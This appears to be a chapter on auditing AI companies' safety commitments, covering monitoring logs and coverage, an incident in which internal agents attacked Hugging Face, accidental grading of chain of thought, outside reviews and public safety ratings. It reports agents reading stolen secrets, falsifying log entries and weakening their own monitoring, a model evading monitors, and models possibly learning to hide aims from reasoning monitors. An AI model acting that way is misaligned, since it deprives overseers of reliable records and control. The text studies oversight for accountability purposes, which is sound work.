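AI development happens on computers that can record the work as it occurs, which is the best reason to expect a narrower gap between policy and practice in AI than in older industries. On a building site, somebody may fill in a safety form from memory at the end of a shift, or fill in a week of forms at once. In AI development, training systems store the settings of each run, code repositories record who changed what, and access controls record who opened which model. An agent leaves a transcript of its commands, often with its written reasoning. An assessor who wants to know when an employee last postponed a test should be able to check when the test started and stopped instead of relying on the employee's word. Faking all these records would mean altering several systems so that they still agreed, which is much harder than backdating a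 form.

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident shows how much a developer can reconstruct from such records. It ends with a table of events timed to the minute, starting at 07:59 UTC on April 20, when an agent wrote a file to the internal service that agents later used to exchange messages. But OpenAI pieced this history together only after the attack, about three months after the agent wrote that first file.

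### Six steps from event to proof

Suppose a company's safety framework contains the commitment "We monitor our internal agents", meaning that an automated system reads what each agent does and raises an alert if an action looks dangerous. Logs can prove that the company kept this commitment only if the company completes six steps.

| Step | What can fail | How the failure shows | Records to ask for |
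|---|---|---|---|
| Record the activity | Nobody connected the monitor to some kinds of work | Agents used computing time, but the monitor has no matching entries | A list of all agent runs, taken from computer-use records, and the monitor's own log |
| Keep the record | The company deletes logs too soon, or saves only the alerts | Nobody can reconstruct an older incident | The retention rules, and a sample from the oldest period they cover |
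| Protect it from alteration | Staff or agents can edit the log | Two copies disagree | A separate copy, and a list of who can change it |
| Examine it | Alerts pile up unread | Alerts have no named reviewer, or someone closed hundreds in a minute | The alert queue, with reviewers and times |
| Act on it | A reviewer sees the problem and lets the work continue | The same behaviour recurs after a confirmed alert | Decisions with reasons, and the times when work stopped and restarted |
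| Open it to someone independent | The company picks the sample | An outsider cannot trace an event chosen at random | The outsider's requests, and what the company refused |

A log of what happened is different from a log of what the monitor checked. For example, a setting turned off Anthropic's bioweapon filter for contractors' conversations for eleven months, affecting 133 million conversations according to The Next Web. The same setting turned off the labels that would have marked dangerous conversations for review. An auditor who read only the list of alerts would have found nothing and might have been reassured. But Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could scan them afterwards with one of its models. Staff read 62 that the scan had flagged as high-risk and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

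Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the company should keep at least one copy of the log where they cannot reach it.

Logs also show how quickly a company acts. According to OpenAI's table, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 on July 19, and responders began stopping the hacking tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI doesn't comment on the delay in its report, but readers can calculate it from the table.

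### How "monitored" can mislead

The figures in this table are invented. They describe one week at a developer that monitors most of its agents.

| Kind of work | Agent sessions | Monitored sessions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 900,000 | 891,000 | 99% |
| Office and data tasks | 90,000 | 81,000 | 90% |
| Hacking tests with safeguards off | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 972,500 | 97.25% |

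This company could truthfully announce that it monitors 97% of its agents' sessions while leaving 95% of its hacking tests unmonitored. If it stopped monitoring hacking tests altogether, overall coverage would fall only to 97.2%. An auditor therefore needs the coverage rate for each kind of work, and the list of work has to come from a source other than the monitor, which has no record of sessions it did not cover.

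Coverage is also only the first factor that determines how many dangerous sessions the company stops. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the monitor flags 80% of the dangerous sessions it reads, staff review half of those flags in time, and they stop the work in 90% of the cases they review. The company would then stop about 36% of the dangerous sessions in coding (0.99 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9) and about 2% in hacking tests.

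According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), roughly half of the text that agents process passes through one of Anthropic's monitors at some point. A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all agent use, and it describes some weaknesses only in the unredacted version of its report. Monitoring half could be adequate if that half includes the most dangerous work, so an auditor should ask for a breakdown of what is monitored. Researchers can read 50 transcripts a week carefully, but the automated stage still makes most of the judgments.

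### What OpenAI monitored before and after

OpenAI before the attack was similar to the invented company. In August, it wrote that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools. In June, it could truthfully have told a visitor that it monitored internal agents, even though this monitoring was not running on the prototype that led the attack.

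OpenAI's two accounts of the earlier monitoring don't quite match. Its post of August 18 lists frontier reinforcement learning runs among the priorities, while the technical report eight days later describes a focus on internal coding "rather than research workloads". The difference matters because the prototype's misbehaviour increased during part of its training. Either monitors covered that training and missed the trend, or they caught it and nobody followed up, or coverage was narrower than the first account suggests. The monitor's log would show which of these happened.

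OpenAI also checked whether its product safeguards would have caught the attack. It found that one, which blocks dangerous hacking requests, would have flagged the models' output. This is weak evidence, because the models' test involved hacking and the safeguard would probably have flagged an honest attempt too. The result was better for auto-review, a safeguard that uses a second model to check commands that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session OpenAI tried.

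On September 1, OpenAI went further and wrote that its production safeguards at the time "would have prevented" the incident. This is believable for a safeguard that blocks a command automatically, but less believable for one that only alerts a person, given how on-call staff handled the June alert.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check every *token* (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. Like the triggers in the frameworks, whether this rule applies depends on the company's own estimate of a model's capability.

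Constantin overstated the overhead of this monitoring by calling it "a fifth of the machine". The 20% is a share of the computing power used to run the monitored models, not of all the company's computing. If the monitored work took up 30% of a company's computing (another invented figure), monitoring would add 6% to the total. That is still a lot of money, and it gives a team with a large experiment a reason to ask for an exemption. An auditor should ask for a list of exemptions that shows who approved each one.

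Coverage is supposed to be complete for Astra, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it includes tool use by both customers and OpenAI. But OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, and Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

This makes a fall in alerts hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Better behaviour probably explains much of this. In a separate test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems, Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But some of the fall could still come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. A company can check by planting sessions with known misbehaviour among the real ones and counting how many the monitor flags.

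### A lapse that OpenAI found in its training records

Stored records can also reveal mistakes that nobody suspected. Monitors read a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought* (CoT), for signs of bad intent. If training rewards or penalises that reasoning, a model may learn to write what the grader likes without behaving any better. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the automated graders that score a model during training.

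In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had seen models' chain of thought by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI discovered this after building an automatic detection system and scanning past training runs. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training episodes for one released model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. An inspector who read policies or interviewed staff would be unlikely to have found this, because the staff did not know about it.

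The records could show what the graders saw, but not what the models learned from it. OpenAI argued that the models had learned little. Seeing the models' reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors could read that reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the mistake had taught the models to leave out signs of dangerous aims.

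Redwood still had a doubt about rare events. If a model mentioned a dangerous aim in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader marked it down each time, that would be about 15 episodes in every million. This is too few to show up in the averages, but companies train models on such a large scale that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the aim. Outsiders can't easily rule this out because OpenAI keeps the amount of training secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but Redwood concluded that the post still would not convince a reader who suspected the company of choosing its evidence.

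Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake more than once, and Redwood reports that it affected 8% of episodes for three of Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood noted that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report. Redwood also did not treat the mistakes as typical of Anthropic's safety work. At OpenAI, keeping reasoning readable is a "core goal" of research, which is weaker than a commitment, so the lapse there is better described as a failure to follow the company's own intended practice than as a broken promise.

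### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI gave outsiders unusually detailed records of the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood describe what they did and did not receive.

The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They had the transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the service the agents used to exchange messages. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the prototype. Their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. The review formally covered events from June 26, but virtually all the data came from July 7 or later.

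The way Wijk and colleagues improved their sample is a good model for auditors. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way cannot show how typical the behaviour was. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the main message board. Wijk and colleagues then chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor can do the same with any two sets of records by picking events from one and looking for them in the other.

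The transcripts still did not show when each action happened, so the assessors had to estimate the times, and most transcripts were missing small pieces. At least 7% contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the assessors found were all small, obvious experiments, but the assessors could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's own report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the monitors read a different copy of the logs from the one the assessors received, so it is worth asking which copy that was.

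Three people could not read all this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. They describe their reliance on Sol as a limitation, reporting that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's August risk report similarly includes a review written by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Using a model from another developer, at least for a second reading, would reduce the risk that the reader shares the faults of the model under review.

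The assessors took no payment, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the arrangement. The assessors disclosed those terms, stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and published findings that embarrassed the company. A reader of the version on the web forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, therefore went too far in objecting that OpenAI's right to redact meant the work "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The reader's stronger point is that OpenAI could refuse future access if it disliked the result.

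Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered one month and ended in mid-March, before agents at OpenAI began leaving each other messages.

### When a log prevents harm

Monitoring has also helped OpenAI stop a problem early. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. While a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, and added a monitor that could interrupt a session. It then replayed some of the earlier tasks and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. By July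 20, staff had had access again for several weeks, and OpenAI had noticed no serious evasion in that time.

OpenAI published this account on the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It had plenty of records in both cases. With the long-running model, people saw the warnings and paused access. Before the attack, staff saw warnings in May and June, but the hacking tests continued. The logs then mostly helped OpenAI work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Logs make a gap between policy and practice much easier to reconstruct, but they prevent one only if somebody reads them and acts in time.

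An assessor who is offered a tour of the monitoring system should ask for a random sample of twenty alerts from the past year and find out what, if anything, the developer did about each one.

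## Judging what public scrutiny can catch

Most people who want to know whether an AI company keeps its word will never see its alerts, so they have to rely on what the company publishes and what reaches the news. Many researchers, campaigners, journalists and bloggers compare each new AI safety framework with the last one line by line, and probably few industries have their safety documents read so closely. Rival developers also have a reason to read these frameworks, since some of their own commitments depend on what competitors do.

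Public scrutiny should narrow the gap between policy and practice if companies lose customers, staff or lawmakers' goodwill when they break promises. It can work even before anyone outside the company notices a problem. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has said that when the company was deciding whether to change its misuse filters or exempt customers from them, colleagues often pointed out that it would have to explain the change in its next public report. He has an interest in showing that such reports matter, but his account is believable, and internal messages could confirm it.

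### What the studies measure

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and sharing information about risks. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if the company itself had published enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, and the whole team settled the differences between the two sets of scores.

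OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the study's average is 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which appears both in a list of companies with no points and in a table with full marks. Companies also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and on testing models by attacking them (35%).

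These scores measure disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and scored nothing for them. A low score on weight security is especially weak evidence of a broken promise, because a company with excellent defences has good reason not to describe them. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because those without image or audio models got the points automatically. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done so anyway to sell the models.

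The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the answers, a modest result given that two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as "protect children". If two careful readers with the same documents cannot agree on whether a company kept a promise, critics will struggle to show that the company broke it.

The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's list is undated, but the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral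 and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The two companies could argue that their models are not dangerous enough to need one, though they knew roughly what their models could do when they signed.

This count measures only whether a developer has published a framework. One that ignored its framework would still pass, and Mistral would fail even if it tested its models more carefully than anyone else.

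For the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Previous grade, winter 2025 | Signed in Seoul | Has published a framework | Answered the institute's 2026 survey |
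|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | Yes | No | No |

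(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ at one point, but a C+ starts at 2.3, so the C in its scorecard is right.)

The index mixes all three kinds of evidence. The grades for safety frameworks mostly measure text, and those for information sharing mostly measure disclosure. The grades for "current harms" come closest to measuring conduct, because they draw on tests of released models and a record of incidents. xAI failed in that area after reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of people, including minors. But the institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume that official reports are truthful. For example, it records Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" because Anthropic said so in the survey.

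The index also mostly grades how good a company's practices are, not whether they match its promises. For example, DeepSeek, which signed no commitments in Seoul, could get an F without breaking a promise.

### When criticism has changed something

Companies sometimes credit critics for changes to their policies. Five weeks after publishing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic issued version 3.1 and said readers had pointed out two unclear passages. It clarified that the AI research threshold depends on the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity, and that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it to.

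The revised policy is more precise but not stricter. Anthropic chose a definition that requires the pace of progress to double, which is harder to meet than one that requires researchers to become twice as productive, because a shortage of computing power, for instance, can keep progress from speeding up as much as productivity does. Anthropic says it had meant this all along. The policy also leaves the company free to pause without promising that it will.

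Vox's 2024 report on OpenAI's exit agreements seems to have achieved more, because OpenAI then dropped the terms, which left more people free to criticise it.

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to put reputational pressure on companies, and it has at least obtained answers from some of them. Cumming (2025), announcing the previous edition for the institute, wrote that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. Some companies have used the survey to share details of whistleblowing policies they had not published. But xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not answer the 2026 one. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". Axios gives no example, and as chair he has an interest in the survey being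 seen to work.

Some evidence comes from an older index that ranks telecoms and technology companies on how well they respect their users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen, who reviewed internal documents from the index's publisher and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index gave campaigners information they could use, but this does not show that companies behaved better.

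Developers may also answer questions from journalists or campaigners with statements that settle very little. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 85% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update materially increases performance. According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added after a follow-up question that Google had carried out additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

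Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That is possible, although a reasoning mode can also score higher by using more computing power on each question. The Midas Project got Google to say that it had done extra evaluations, but it probably cannot take credit for the model card, which Google would have needed for the new model anyway.

A policy change that follows criticism can easily seem to result from it. In July 2026, the institute urged OpenAI to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Two months later, OpenAI proposed a legal duty to notify organisations whose systems a developer's model has broken into. The Hugging Face breach, which became public in between, explains the proposal far better. To find out whether criticism worked, an assessor should check internal drafts from before the criticism to see whether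 the company was already planning the change.

Some criticism has had no visible effect. The institute called on Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause, and Anthropic has not. Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place in the institute's index despite the retreat. The institute's reviewers said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. A customer or employee who disapproves therefore has no obviously better company to go to, so reputational pressure works poorly.

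### What outsiders miss

Critics depend on what a company publishes or fails to keep secret. No outsider could have known that OpenAI's graders had seen its models' reasoning during training, because the evidence was in the company's records. Outsiders are more likely to catch a failure when it harms someone outside the company. Hugging Face, for example, reported an intruder before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

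Companies that disclose their lapses look worse than companies that never check their own compliance, because critics can quote the disclosures. The list of lapses that Anthropic published in October 2024 even included a technicality. The company had replaced some placeholder test tasks with better ones, although one reading of its policy required it to amend the policy first.

In the index, the institute similarly criticised OpenAI for finishing outside tests only after "some period of broad internal use", which it knew because OpenAI had disclosed it. No other company in the index had explained how its outside testing related to internal use, so the others may have done the same or worse.

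Suppose one company breaks four promises and reports them all, while another breaks twenty and reports none, and outsiders discover two of the twenty. Critics will list four breaches at the first company and two at the second, so the second will look more reliable even though it broke five times as many promises.

Raters have no agreed way to interpret a lack of public evidence. Some of the institute's reviewers found little to evaluate in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral handle whistleblowing. Others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies, which could mean that staff are content or that they are afraid to speak.

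Ratings can also reward better writing. A company could raise its SaferAI score by copying clauses from its rivals, even if it never acted on them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

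Testing the models themselves avoids this problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes attacks on four models under identical conditions. Two models' safeguards held, and the other two models' safeguards were each broken for under $300. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a similar effort to compare how models behave as agents. Such tests can reveal ineffective compliance that would not be visible in a company's documents. But they only work on models that outsiders can use, so they would have missed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

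### Whether campaigners can be fair raters

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. Axios points out that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, whose general counsel publicly sided with OpenAI's critics over GPT-5.3-Codex. Two of the 37 indicators have little to do with how safely a company works: whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Z.ai's chief executive signed that call, but the company still hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

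Mistral made a more specific complaint, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers decide which safety controls to add. This is a reasonable objection to grading Mistral on filters that its customers are supposed to build, but it does not excuse the missing framework. xAI responded to the previous edition with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated reply, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The newspaper also notes that xAI's founder, Elon Musk, supported the institute in its early years, but the company still did not get a good grade.

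A campaign group's views affect which questions it asks and how harshly it grades the answers, but they have much less influence on its reporting of simple facts. Anyone can check, for example, whether Mistral has published a framework. The institute publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers, so a reader who distrusts the grades can use the evidence instead. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's overall grade.

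Agreement between raters is weaker evidence than it seems when they share methods or sources. Wang and colleagues, SaferAI and the institute all rank Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two. But the institute used SaferAI's indicators for judging frameworks and some of SaferAI's evidence, and all three rely heavily on what companies publish, so they could all repeat an error in a company's own account.

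### Sorting the criticisms

An assessor will learn more by sorting critics' allegations than by averaging the grades they give. The assessor can sort each allegation by which form of gap it would be if true, and by whether outsiders could have seen the evidence. The table does this for six allegations.

| Criticism | Form of gap, if true | Could outsiders see the evidence? | What would settle it |
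|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and Z.ai never published the frameworks they promised | Unkept commitment | Yes | A published framework, with its date |
| Google updated Deep Think without the new evaluations it had promised | Unkept commitment | Partly; the scores were public, but the test records were not | The test dates and the exact model version tested |
| Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause | Withdrawn commitment | Yes, by comparing the two texts | Nothing more for the withdrawal itself; board papers for the reasons |
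| Anthropic's framework for California defines levels of risk without binding safeguards, as Gallagher alleges | Untestable commitment | Yes, from the wording | A close reading of the text |
| A released model's safeguards fail under a cheap attack | Ineffective compliance, if the company had applied the safeguards it promised | Yes, by testing the model | Repeating the attack on the current version |
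| OpenAI finished outside tests after staff were already using a model widely | Ineffective compliance, unless it had promised to test first | Only because OpenAI disclosed it | The dates of first internal use and of each test |

When the evidence is public, the assessor only needs to confirm wording and dates, which may take an afternoon. The assessor's access to the company is more useful for allegations like the one about Deep Think, where outsiders saw enough to become suspicious but couldn't confirm what had happened.

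The assessor should then list the commitments that nobody has criticised and ask, for each one, whether an outsider could have noticed a breach. If a company had stopped monitoring half of its internal agents last month, probably nobody outside would have complained yet.
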